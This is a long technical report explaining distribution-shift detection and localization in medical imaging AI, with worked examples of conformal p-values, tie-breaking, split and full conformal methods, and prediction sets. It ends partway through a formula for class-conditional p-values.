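# Detecting distribution shift with conformal prediction and any scoring function

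## What is distribution shift, and what does a scoring function do?

Distribution shift, or drift, is a change in the probability distribution that generates data, either between two data sets or over time. Developers fit and check a machine learning model on data from one period, and the accuracy they measure holds for later data only if the distribution stays the same. Conformal methods are statistical tests that can detect such a change. A model assigns each observation a number, called its score, and the tests compare the scores of new observations with those of reference data from before any shift. The tests use only the ranking of the scores, so a user can limit the rate of false alarms without knowing how the model works.

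In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated a Google system for breast screening in the United Kingdom. The system reads mammograms and recommends recalling a woman for further tests when its cancer score passes a threshold. It recalled 6.3% of women on images from an older Hologic machine and 10.9% on images from a newer Hologic machine. The team then ran the system at 12 London screening sites in 2023 and 2024, using thresholds based on 2016 data and without letting it influence care. At the two services involved, it recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the team made the thresholds stricter. The system still separated cancers from healthy cases as well as before, but the old thresholds no longer suited the women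 and machines of 2023. Its AUC, the probability that a random cancer case scores higher than a random healthy one, was 0.98 in both the old and new data.

Changes of this kind are routine. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected the settings of 498 British mammography systems. They found seven models in use, some with up to seven versions of the workstation software. They also describe an earlier study in which an AI reader recalled several times as many cases after a software upgrade whose effect on the images people could hardly see.

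It is hard to predict how much accuracy a model will lose on images from a new scanner. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, trained classifiers on images from one group of scanners and tested them on images from another. For tumors in prostate MRI, the AUC of a model trained on Siemens images fell from 0.791 to 0.505, about the level of random guessing, when it was tested on images from another manufacturer's scanners. For a task on CT scans of throat cancer, the AUC of a model trained on GE images barely changed after a similar switch of manufacturer, going from 0.749 to 0.751.

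### Kinds of shift

X is the input, here a mammogram, and Y is its label, here cancer or no cancer. The usual name for a shift depends on which part of the joint distribution of X and Y changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the example of a demographic group that is more common in the training population than in the population the model is later used on. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists differences in scanners and acquisition protocols as a common cause in hospitals.

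Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). If pathologists adopt a stricter definition of cancer, the same image may need a different label, even though the images have not changed.

In label shift, the frequency of the labels, P(Y), changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes more common, but diseased tissue looks the same as before. Medical writers often call this prevalence shift. Label shift generally changes P(Y | X) too, so the categories of shift overlap. For example, if a pattern appears in 80% of mammograms with cancer and 5% of those without, and 1% of women have cancer, then a woman whose image shows the pattern has cancer with probability 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or about 14%. If 2% of women have cancer, the probability is about 25%.

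Real cases also don't always fit the definitions neatly. A new scanner counts as covariate shift only if a given image is as likely to show a tumor as it was before. If the new scanner sharpens edges, a pattern that used to suggest a tumor may now be an ordinary duct, in which case P(Y | X) has changed too. In London, Kelly and colleagues suspected that newer machines, a different mix of cases, and human readers who were recalling fewer patients had all contributed to the shift.

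The distinctions matter in practice because the remedies differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that lightly recalibrating a model's outputs can often repair the effects of a prevalence shift, but may badly damage the model's calibration if the cause was a covariate shift.

Much of the literature on data streams uses "concept drift" for any change of distribution. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) do so in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, and note that a change in P(Y | X) is usually called "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift". Below, "concept shift" always has the narrower meaning of a change in the relation of labels to inputs.

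### Whether, when and where

Hinder and colleagues allow each observation in a stream to have its own distribution, and they define drift as at least two of these distributions being different. Equivalently, there is drift when the data and the time of observation are statistically dependent, which means that an observation provides some information about when it arrived.

Drift detection means deciding whether a shift has occurred. The data may be two complete batches, such as last year's mammograms and this month's, or a stream that requires a new decision with each image.

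Finding when the shift began is a separate task, because an alarm in a stream can only come after the change. The number of observations in between is the detection delay. Some shifts have no single starting date. For example, old and new machines may run side by side for a year while the share of new ones grows, or a distribution may come and go with the seasons.

Drift localization is the task of finding which observations the shift affects. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2026) defines affected observations as the points x for which the distribution of observation times, given x, differs from the overall distribution of times. When there are equally many observations before and after some date, an unaffected observation is equally likely to come from either side of it. If a hospital replaces one of its ten scanners, the images from the other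 nine are unaffected.

An overall figure can be a poor guide to a local change, as the mammography data show. Of the 82,532 women whose images came from the two Hologic machines, only 4,692 had been on the newer one. The recall rate for both groups combined is about 6.6%, which is only 0.3 percentage points above the rate on the older machine, even though the rate on the newer machine is 4.6 points higher than on the older one.

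### Tests and their errors

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data may refute. Here the claim is that no shift has occurred, so new observations come from the same distribution as the reference data. A false alarm, or type I error, means rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Power is the probability of rejecting it when it is false, which here means detecting a real shift.

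A p-value is a number computed from the data that is unlikely to be small if the null hypothesis holds. More precisely, under the null hypothesis, the probability that p ≤ τ is at most τ for every τ between 0 and 1. Someone who runs a single test and raises an alarm whenever p ≤ 0.05 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The p-value is not the probability that no shift has occurred, which also depends on how common shifts are.

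A random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, without regard to the data, meets this definition of validity, but as a shift detector it has a power of only 5% at the 5% level. To be useful, a valid test also needs high power. Roschewitz and colleagues measured how much power can vary between tests on a task close to the one above. They took sets of 250 mammography exams in which the mix of scanners differed from the mix in the reference data. A test that compared the diagnostic model's outputs detected 25% of these shifts, while tests that compared image features from trained neural networks detected at least 80%. When a test with low power detects no shift, the result is therefore very little evidence that nothing has changed.

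### Exchangeability

To control false alarms, a test needs some assumption about how data behave when there is no shift. The standard assumption is that observations are independent draws from one distribution. Conformal methods require only a weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the observations is equally likely.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent observations. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two numbers, each 0 or 1. The outcomes (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability 3/8, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/8. Swapping the two numbers changes no probability, so they are exchangeable. They are not independent, because independence would give each outcome probability 1/4. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses another example, a fixed data set that has been thoroughly shuffled,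 to guarantee exchangeability without independence.

Now suppose a hundred mammograms from an old scanner are followed by a hundred from a new one that makes brighter images. The observed order, with the bright images at the end, is far more probable than one in which bright and dark images alternate. The sequence is therefore not exchangeable, and a test may detect this.

A sequence can also fail to be exchangeable without what most people would call a shift. In a stable climate, for example, warm days tend to follow warm days, and shuffling the temperature record would break that pattern. A test of exchangeability may raise an alarm on such data, and it would be correct, because the data are not exchangeable. Sometimes grouping the data into larger units solves the problem. In the mammography study by Roschewitz and colleagues, each exam contains four images, and images of the same woman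 resemble each other. The researchers kept each exam's images together when sampling and shuffling, because separating them can inflate the rate of false alarms.

Exchangeability also does not guarantee that the reference data resemble the data used to build the model. If a hospital collects its reference images after the new scanner has arrived, they may be exchangeable with later images, and no test that compares the two sets will reveal that both differ from the data used to build the model.

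### Scores and thresholds

A mammogram has millions of pixel values, and a few hundred images are far too few to compare distributions over that many variables directly. A scoring function is any rule that turns an observation into one number. In this report, a higher score means a more unusual observation, though sources differ on this. A classifier's confidence, for example, is high for ordinary inputs, so its sign needs to be reversed.

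One common score is the entropy of a classifier's output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. If the classifier assigns probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the possible labels, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ. With two labels and natural logarithms, it is 0.06 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.69 when they are equal.

Another score is the distance from the new observation to the nearest training point, usually after a neural network has turned each image into a shorter list of numbers. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) detects covariate shift with a variant, the distance to the nearest other point in the stream so far. A third score is the negative logarithm of the new input's density under a fitted density model, which estimates how probable each kind of input is, so rare inputs score high. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*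 (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) mentions such likelihoods as a possible basis for a score, along with the confidence that a large language model states in words.

When labels arrive, the score can be the prediction error, which for a numerical prediction f(x) is the absolute difference |y − f(x)|. Of these four scores, only this one can reveal a pure concept shift, because the distribution of a fixed score that depends only on the input stays the same when the input distribution does. But labels are often late. Kelly and colleagues allowed 39 months of follow-up to establish which women in their historical data had cancer, and in the London trial they had to monitor the recall rate instead.

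As Shaer and colleagues observe, if the scores from a fixed scoring function shift, the data must have shifted too. But the data can shift without changing the scores, because scoring discards information. Which shifts can be detected therefore depends on the scoring function, and one that gives every image a score of zero can't detect any. The reference data must also be observations that the scoring function has not already used. For example, if the score is an image's distance to the nearest training image, every training image scores zero because it is its own nearest neighbor. If training images served as the reference, almost every new image would then look unusual.

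One way to use a score is to raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey of methods for spotting unusual medical images, formulates the whole problem as finding a score function and a threshold-based detector. The false-alarm rate of a threshold c is the probability that an ordinary observation scores above c, but that probability depends on the distribution of ordinary scores, which is unknown and changes with every model.

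A popular rule of thumb is to raise an alarm when a score is more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 0.13% of ordinary observations exceed this threshold. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, 1.8% do. Across all possible distributions, the figure can be as high as 10%. For a service that reads 10,000 images a month, the rule could therefore produce about 13, 180 or 1,000 false alarms a month, depending on the distribution.

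Hand-set limits on averages have a similar problem. The London team aimed to keep the AI's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. If we ignore the human reader and assume the AI's true recall rate is a steady 5%, chance alone will push the observed rate above 7% in about 8% of batches of 200 women, but almost never in batches of 2,000. A two-point margin may be clinically sensible, but it doesn't correspond to any particular rate of false alarms.

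Conformal methods close this gap by replacing the raw score with its rank among the reference scores and computing a conformal p-value from that rank. If the old and new observations are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, ties aside, whatever the model and the distribution of its scores. *Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2003) introduced online conformal testing, which applies this idea to observations as they arrive. When Vovk reviewed the field in *Testing randomness* (2019), every known online test of exchangeability was still conformal. Researchers have since developed other kinds, including one that bets on the order of pairs of observations.

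## Why do tests that divide the data into groups miss drift?

A local change may hardly affect an overall figure, as with the two Hologic machines, and a test on the whole data set can also miss it. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) generated data in which one randomly chosen subgroup drifted, and found that common drift detectors may fail when the subgroup is small. Dividing the data into groups and comparing time periods within each can still miss the drift, because groups formed without regard to time often fit the drifting region badly. Learning better groups uses up samples that the test needs.

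### Drift as dependence on time

Drift makes an observation X and its arrival time T statistically dependent. This means that P(X ∈ A, T ∈ W) differs from P(X ∈ A) P(T ∈ W) for some set A of possible observations and some period W, in the notation of the 2024 part of the drift survey by Hinder and colleagues. Suppose half of a hospital's images date from this year and 10% of all its images are very bright. Without drift, about 5% of the images would be both bright and from this year. If the true figure is 8%, a bright image has an 80% chance of being from this year, so brightness helps predict when an image was taken.

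In the same notation, the affected observations form the drifting region:

L = {x : P(T | X = x) ≠ P(T)}.

If two equally large windows of data, one before some date and one after it, have densities p₀ and p₁, then Bayes' rule gives P(after | X = x) = p₁(x) / (p₀(x) + p₁(x)). This probability is 1/2 exactly where the two densities are equal, so the drifting region consists of the points that have become more or less common.

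The drifting region can be larger than expected because shares must add up to 100%. In the example, the other 90% of images include 42 percentage points from this year and 48 from earlier. An ordinary image therefore has only a 47% chance of being from this year, so it also belongs to the drifting region, even if ordinary images look the same as before. A change stays local only if the rest of the data keep their share. In the earlier case of one replaced scanner out of ten, the other nine must keep the same workload. *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the region as the smallest set that must be removed for the remaining data to show no drift, and requires the set's total share to stay constant over time.

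P(T | X = x) is also what a probabilistic classifier estimates when it learns to predict the time window of a sample. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *Localization of Concept Drift*, used this fact to reduce drift localization to supervised learning. In the version that the 2023 paper sets out, a drift detector first supplies the date of the change, and each sample gets the label "before" or "after". For each sample in turn, the procedure trains a classifier on all the others and obtains a probability q that the sample came after the change. It then compares q with h, the share of "after" labels among the other samples, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

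q log(q/h) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − h)).

With h = 0.5 and base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for q = 0.5, about 0.03 for q = 0.6 and about 0.53 for q = 0.9. The procedure marks the sample as drifting if the divergence reaches a chosen threshold.

Choosing that threshold is the hard part, because a classifier trained on limited data will rarely output exactly 0.5, even if nothing has changed. A simple solution is to divide the samples into groups. If there is no drift and the windows are the same size, the number of "after" samples in a group is distributed roughly like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, so the binomial distribution gives a p-value.

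### Groups formed without regard to time

The kdq-tree, which Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues described in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams* (2006), is one of the oldest tools for drift localization. The method starts with a box that contains all the data and cuts it at its midpoint along the first axis. It then cuts each half the same way along the second axis, and keeps cycling through the axes. It stops cutting a box when the box holds fewer than a set number of points, 100 in their experiments, or when its sides reach a minimum length.

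The algorithm builds the boxes from the earlier window and counts the points from each window in every box. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of counts measures the overall change. To estimate how large this divergence can get by chance, the algorithm draws 500 resamples from the data and splits each into two artificial windows. After detecting a change, it looks for where the change occurred using Kulldorff's statistic, which measures how strongly the two windows differ in their share of points inside a given box.

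A quad-tree also cuts boxes through the middle, but along every axis at once. In d dimensions each box splits into 2ᵈ smaller ones, or 4 in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. Dasu and colleagues designed the kdq-tree partly to avoid this growth, but the shortage of data remains. Suppose 10,000 points evenly fill the kdq-tree's starting box. After seven rounds of cuts each box holds about 78 points, and the cutting stops. In two dimensions, seven rounds divide one axis into 16 parts and the other into 8. In ten dimensions, they halve seven of the axes and never cut the other three. A change in the distribution along only those three axes leaves the expected count in every box the same.

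Other methods use variants of k-means, which places k centers among the data and assigns each point to the nearest one. The cells then follow clusters in the data instead of the coordinate axes, and the test again compares how many points from each window fall in each cell. Hinder and colleagues, who also list a quad-tree method from 2024, point out that all these methods ignore the time of observation when they divide the data. A cluster of similar images may therefore have nothing to do with what changed.

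A test that divides the data into cells and counts the points in each one misses any movement within a cell. In their survey, Hinder and colleagues give the example of a distribution concentrated on a single point that moves along a line. If the point moves from 0 to 1/8 and the cells are 1/8 wide, it stays in the first cell until it reaches 1/8, so the counts do not change before then. Cells half as wide would reveal the movement, but halving the width in d dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵈ.

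Some authors avoid this explosion by looking at one feature at a time, but this can miss changes in the relationship between features. In the 2023 preprint of the survey, Hinder and colleagues tested detectors on normally distributed data in which the correlation between two features changed sign while the distribution of each feature stayed the same. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, applied to each feature separately, performed about as well as random guessing.

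LDD-DIS, a method from 2017, replaces fixed cells with a neighborhood around each sample. It finds the sample's k nearest neighbors among the data from both windows, divides the number from the other window by the number from the sample's own window, and subtracts 1. A balanced neighborhood scores 0. If 15 neighbors come from the other window and 5 from the sample's own, the score is 2, and if the counts are reversed, it is about −0.67. To judge whether a score is unusual, LDD-DIS shuffles the window labels to estimate how much the scores vary without drift, then compares the real score with a normal distribution. Because the scores are lopsided around 0, as in this example, the normal distribution is a good approximation only when k is large.

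The neighborhoods adapt to the density of the data, but they are computed from distances that include every feature. If two features drift and fifty others are noise, the noise features mostly determine which samples count as neighbors. A group may then mix a few drifting samples with many unaffected ones. Suppose a group of 100 samples includes 10 drifting ones, all from the later window, and 90 others split evenly between the windows. The group then has 55 late samples and 45 early ones, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37. If the 10 drifting samples formed their own group, the p-value would be 0.002.

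### Groups learned from time

A decision tree can form groups that fit the drift much better. In the method that Hinder and colleagues introduced in 2022, the tree learns to predict T from X. At each step, the training algorithm compares many possible cuts and keeps one that separates early samples from late ones well. If only brightness has changed, the tree can cut on brightness alone. The groups are the tree's leaves, which are the boxes left when cutting stops.

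However, a tree can also separate random noise. If no two samples are identical, a tree that grows without limit can put early and late samples into different leaves even when there is no drift. The counts of training samples in the leaves are therefore not evidence of drift, and a valid binomial test needs samples that were not used to build the tree.

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random resample of the data. The average is usually more accurate than any one tree. But each tree divides the data into different leaves, so the forest has no single set of groups in which to count held-out samples and apply a binomial test. One can still rank samples by how far the forest's prediction is from the base rate, but this ranking doesn't provide a cutoff. Hinder and colleagues call the forest version "purely heuristic", though they wrote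 in their 2024 survey that the distribution of a forest's scores without drift can be calculated analytically.

### Good groups or enough test data

Suppose a hospital has 120 images, half from before some date and half from after it. It trains a decision tree on 60 images and holds out the other 60 for testing. If the tree has 10 leaves of equal size, each contains 6 held-out images.

Now suppose all 6 images in one leaf come from the same window, which is the best split the tree could make. Without drift, the probability of 6 late images is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, and the probability of 6 early ones is the same, so the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. That is below the usual limit of 0.05 for a single test, but testing ten leaves gives ten chances of a false alarm. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005. No leaf with 6 images can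 have a p-value that low, however strong the drift is.

With 9 images in a leaf, a perfect split would just pass the corrected test, with a p-value of 2/512, or about 0.004. But real splits are rarely perfect. If a late image in the leaf is four times as likely as an early one, as with the bright images above, a leaf with 40 held-out images has about an 84% chance of passing. Ten such leaves would need 400 held-out images.

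The hospital could use fewer, larger groups, but these can again mix affected images with unaffected ones. If the 60 held-out images fall into three groups of 20, the 6 one-sided images may share a group with 14 unaffected ones, 7 from each window. The split is then 13 to 7, with a p-value of 0.26 before any correction. Holding out more images doesn't solve the problem either, because the tree then has fewer to learn from and its leaves fit the drift less well.

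Hinder and colleagues conclude that both choices lead to low power, and they propose a conformal test that needs no groups. In the hospital example, testing each group on its own loses power because the test in any one leaf uses only 6 of the 60 held-out images.

### What the comparisons found

In a 2024 survey, Hinder and colleagues compared kdq-trees, LDD-DIS and the random forest on artificial data. The samples were spread evenly over a square, and the drift moved the square a short way along its diagonal. Samples in the overlap of the old and new squares counted as unaffected, and the rest as drifting. They added pure noise features and gave each method the true time of the change. They scored the methods by AUC, which measured how well each one separated drifting samples from unaffected ones.

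The random forest did best overall. LDD-DIS rarely reached an AUC of 0.6, and kdq-trees were only slightly better than random guessing (AUC 0.5). Adding noise features made all the methods worse. The forest performed fairly well when the drift lay along the coordinate axes, because it could learn which features mattered. Rotating the data so that the drift involved combinations of features sharply reduced its performance. Each tree in the forest splits along one axis at a time, so it needs many splits to follow a slanted boundary.

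These results come from a single kind of artificial data, but the data were simple and the methods were given the time of the drift, so the poor scores are hard to blame on the difficulty of the task. The forest's high AUC shows only that it ranks well. AUC depends on the order of the scores, not on a threshold, so a high value doesn't show that a method can keep false alarms at a chosen rate.

Grouping works much better with few dimensions and plenty of data. Dasu and colleagues tested kdq-trees on a stream of five million points with 99 changes in the correlation between two features, using windows of 10,000 points. With those two features alone, the method detected 97 changes on time and one late, with four false alarms. When the researchers added two features that never changed, it detected 89 on time. With eight such features, it detected 65 on time and 12 late, and missed 22. For a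 stream with smaller changes in correlation, doubling the window to 20,000 points raised timely detections from 43 to 62. The survey's main comparisons used 250 or 750 samples and involved the harder task of identifying which samples had drifted, so these results don't contradict it.

Kdq-trees also take little computation. On an ordinary computer of the time, updating the counts and the divergence took about 0.035 milliseconds per observation in ten dimensions. Setting up the boxes and the 500 resamples for a window of 10,000 points took about six seconds, and the algorithm repeats that work only after it reports a change.

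Groups can also be easy to interpret. A small decision tree might show that the change affects women over 60 who were screened on one type of machine, so a hospital would know where to look. A list of unusual scores gives no such description. But Hinder and colleagues note that people can't easily interpret a tree with several hundred leaves, or one that splits on individual pixels of an image.

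## How does a conformal p-value make any score usable as a test?

A random forest can rank samples well, but like most scoring functions, it doesn't supply a cutoff. We could easily set one if we knew the distribution of ordinary scores. The probability that an ordinary observation looks at least as strange as the new one would then be an exact p-value, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. A conformal p-value estimates that probability from a sample of ordinary scores, called the reference scores, with a small correction that makes it valid for any number of reference observations.

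### The formula

Suppose there are n reference scores, and the new observation has the score S. Its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as S) / (n + 1).

The 1 in the numerator counts the new score itself, so p is the share of all n + 1 scores that are at least as high as the new one.

Suppose a hospital has 19 reference mammograms, and the three highest reference scores are 9.1, 7.4 and 6.8. A new image that scores 7.0 has two reference scores above it, so p = 3/20, or 0.15. An image that scores 9.5 has none above it, so p = 1/20, or 0.05. At the 5% level, only the second image raises an alarm.

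Without the correction, the second image would have a p-value of 0/19, or zero, and would raise an alarm at any level. But an ordinary image has the highest of the twenty scores one time in twenty, so even a test at the 1% level would have a 5% false alarm rate.

### Why the p-value is valid

The proof starts from the null hypothesis that the n reference observations and the new one are exchangeable. Applying the same fixed scoring function to each gives n + 1 exchangeable scores.

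Let k be α(n + 1), rounded down to a whole number. The p-value is at most α exactly when at most k of the n + 1 scores, including the new one, are at least as high as the new score. In any list of n + 1 numbers, at most k entries can meet this condition. If all the numbers differ, these are the k highest. Ties can only reduce how many entries meet it, because each tied entry is counted as at least as high as the others.

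Because the scores are exchangeable, the new score is no more likely than any other to be one of these entries. Its probability of being one is therefore at most k/(n + 1) ≤ α, so P(p ≤ α) ≤ α.

With 19 reference scores and α = 0.10, for example, k is 2. An ordinary image raises an alarm only if its score is among the top two of the twenty, which has a 10% probability if there are no ties.

This argument holds regardless of how the model works, how many variables the data have or how good the score is. The model's training data don't need to resemble the reference data. For example, a model trained on American mammograms can score British ones, and the p-values are valid as long as the British reference images and the new image are exchangeable.

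The result also gives a threshold on the raw score. With 999 reference scores and α = 0.01, an observation raises an alarm if it scores above the tenth-highest reference score. This threshold will be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean if ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, and about 3.6 if they follow an exponential distribution. Unlike the three-standard-deviation rule, this method doesn't require the user to know which distribution applies.

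Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the conformal p-value is also the p-value of a permutation test, which compares the observed order of the data with every possible reordering. Each of the n + 1 scores comes last in an equal share of the orderings, so p is exactly the share of orderings that put a score at least as high as S in last place.

### The smallest possible p-value

With n reference scores, a conformal p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19 reference scores, since with 18 the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 0.053, and no observation can raise an alarm. The 1% level needs 99 reference scores and the 0.1% level needs 999. To average one false alarm a month, a service that reads 10,000 images a month has to test each image at the 0.01% level, which takes 9,999 reference images.

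The test is stricter than it needs to be when its level falls between two possible p-values. With 30 reference scores, the two smallest possible p-values are 1/31 (0.032) and 2/31 (0.065), so a test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of at most 3.2%.

The limit also hides how extreme an observation is. In the hospital example, images that score 9.5 and 950 both have a p-value of 0.05. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a software package with an option that avoids this limit. The option fits a smooth curve to the distribution of the reference scores and calculates the p-value from it, so the p-value can be arbitrarily small. But the curve is an extrapolation beyond the highest reference score, and the authors warn that the guarantee no longer holds.

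### Ties

The formula counts a tied reference score as if it were higher than the new one. This keeps the test valid but can make it very weak. Suppose a score is 1 for 10% of ordinary images and 0 for the rest. With 999 reference images, about 100 score 1, so a new image that scores 1 has a p-value of about 0.10. A test at the 5% level will therefore almost never raise an alarm, even if a shift increases the share of images that score 1 from 10% to 60%.

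Random tie-breaking fixes this. Let H be the number of reference scores strictly higher than the new one, and T the number of scores equal to it, including the new score itself. With a random number U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the data, the p-value becomes

p = (H + U × T) / (n + 1).

In the example, an image that scores 1 now has a p-value spread evenly between 0 and about 0.10, so it raises an alarm about half the time. After the shift, about 30% of all images raise an alarm. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this p-value is exactly uniform under exchangeability, so the probability that p ≤ α is α for every α.

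The randomized p-value can also be below 1/(n + 1), because the new score always ties with itself. If the new score is the highest of twenty, p is U/20, which ranges from 0 to 0.05. A p-value of 0.001 would then come from a small draw of U and would be no stronger evidence about the image than any other value in that range. Two people who analyze the same data can also get different p-values. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the randomized version to monitor deployed models, where exact uniformity helps when combining evidence over time.

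### What "any scoring function" leaves out

Hinder and colleagues describe conformal prediction as "compatible with any scoring function". Any type of model can provide the scores, but there is a condition on how the model is trained. The first step of the proof applied one fixed function to all n + 1 observations. If that function depends on the reference data but not on the new observation, the scores may not be exchangeable.

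The nearest-neighbor score from earlier is zero for every training image, so the test fails if those images also serve as the reference data. If a hospital uses its 19 training images this way, any new image that isn't an exact copy of one has a p-value of 1/20. The test then raises an alarm for every ordinary image, though its nominal false-alarm rate is 5%. More data make the problem worse. With 999 training images, the p-value drops to 0.001, which looks like strong evidence of a shift.

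Most models memorize less completely, but their errors on training data still tend to be lower than on new data. The reference data can also influence the score after training. In an exercise, Angelopoulos and colleagues ask why the guarantee fails if a user picks whichever of two trained models has the lower error on the reference data. This choice favors a model that happens to fit the reference observations, and it doesn't take the new observation into account.

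Cleaning the reference data by score causes a similar problem. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 ordinary reference images and discards the 50 with the highest scores because they look like outliers. A test at the 1% level then raises an alarm if a new image scores above the ninth-highest remaining score, which was originally the 59th-highest. An ordinary image scores that high with probability 59/1,001, so the false alarm rate is 5.9%.

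The simpler of two ways to meet the condition is to fix the scoring function before looking at the reference data. The other is to fit the function using both the reference data and the new observation, treating them all the same way, so that swapping them wouldn't change it. Angelopoulos and colleagues call such a score symmetric, meaning that the order of the data used to fit it doesn't matter. A model that gives more weight to recent observations isn't symmetric, but one trained on the data in random order can be, because shuffling the data beforehand doesn't change the probabilities of the possible fitted models.

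The nearest-neighbor score becomes symmetric if each observation's score is its distance to the nearest other observation, including the new one. Suppose four reference images have brightness 1, 2, 4 and 7, and a new image has brightness 12. The five distances are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, so the new image has the highest score and p = 1/5. If the new image had brightness 8, its distance would be 1, and the distance for the image at 7 would fall from 3 to 1. All five scores would then be at least 1, so p would be 1.

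Symmetry also lets a model learn from the new data what a shift looks like. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2025) describes one such method, AdaDetect, which Marandon and colleagues published in 2024. It sets aside part of the old data as reference data and mixes them with the new observations. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the rest of the old data from this mixture. Everything in the mixture has the same training label, so the classifier can't favor the reference data or the new observations by memorizing them. But if the new observations share an unusual feature, the classifier can learn to look for it. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) explains that it is much easier to detect something after seeing some examples of it.

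### Split and full conformal methods

Split conformal methods fix the score in advance by dividing the old data into a training set and a reference set. Full conformal methods use all the old data for both purposes and also train on the new observation, so that the score treats every observation alike. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that this symmetry condition matters for full methods but holds trivially for split ones.

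Suppose a hospital has 120 old images. A split method might train on 60 and use the other 60 as reference data, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/61, or about 0.016. A full method trains on all 120 and the new image, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/121, or about 0.008. Its model may also be better because it learns from about twice as much data. But to test 1,000 new images one at a time, the full method has to train 1,000 models, while the split method trains one.

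Lee and colleagues point out that splitting also makes the result depend on which observations fall in which half, so a user could try several splits and report the most convenient one. Their full method can train a single scoring function for a whole batch of new observations, which greatly reduces the computation.

Memorization can still make the test fail with full methods. If a model memorizes everything it sees, including the new observation, all the scores may be zero. Every p-value is then 1 under the original formula, so the test never raises an alarm and misses every shift. When the hospital reused its training images, memorization had the opposite effect and caused constant false alarms.

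Cross-validation is a compromise that divides the old data into, say, ten parts and trains ten models, each on nine of the parts. Every old observation then gets a score from a model that wasn't trained on it, so all 120 images can serve as reference data. Hennhöfer and colleagues include several such methods in their package, but caution that the guarantees vary by method and don't match the exact guarantee of a split.

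Splitting is much less of a drawback for a model already in use, because the developer has finished training and the hospital only has to collect reference images that the model hasn't seen. The package by Hennhöfer and colleagues has a mode that leaves the existing model unchanged and uses new data only to compute reference scores.

### Prediction sets

Conformal p-values can also measure how well a label fits an input. The score then depends on both, and is high when the label y seems wrong for the input x. The first example in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) sets the score to 1 minus the probability that a classifier assigns to y. Each reference observation gets the score of its true label. For a new input, the method computes a p-value for every possible label, and the labels whose p-values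 exceed α form the prediction set.

Suppose a classifier gives a new mammogram a 30% probability of cancer, so "cancer" scores 0.7 and "no cancer" scores 0.3. If one of 19 reference scores is at least 0.7 and six are at least 0.3, the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10 for "cancer" and 7/20 = 0.35 for "no cancer". The prediction set contains both labels at α = 0.05 but only "no cancer" at α = 0.10.

The set leaves out the true label only if that label's p-value is at most α, which happens with probability at most α, so the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, when no scores are tied, this probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the sets don't contain the true label much more often than they need to.

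A prediction set can also be empty. If the classifier was nearly certain of the correct label for almost every reference image, an image with a 50% probability for each label may have a p-value below α for both. The image is then unusual under either label, which may be a sign of a shift.

A full conformal method has to retrain the model for each new input and each possible label. A numerical label can take infinitely many values, but some models have shortcuts. In linear regression, solving 2n simple equations finds all the points at which the p-value can change.

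### Comparing within one class

The guarantee for prediction sets is an average over all observations, so it can hold even if the sets fail completely on a rare class. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reference women have cancer, and a useless classifier gives every woman the same cancer probability, 1%. The label "cancer" always scores 0.99. Only the ten reference women with cancer score that high, so the label's p-value is 11/1,001, or 0.011. The label "no cancer" always scores 0.01, which every reference woman matches or exceeds, so its p-value is 1. At α = 0.05, every prediction set therefore contains only "no cancer", which is correct for about 99% of women but misses every cancer.

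A class-conditional p-value compares the new observation only with reference data from the class in question:

p_y = (1 + number of reference scores in class y at least as high as S) / (n_y + 1),

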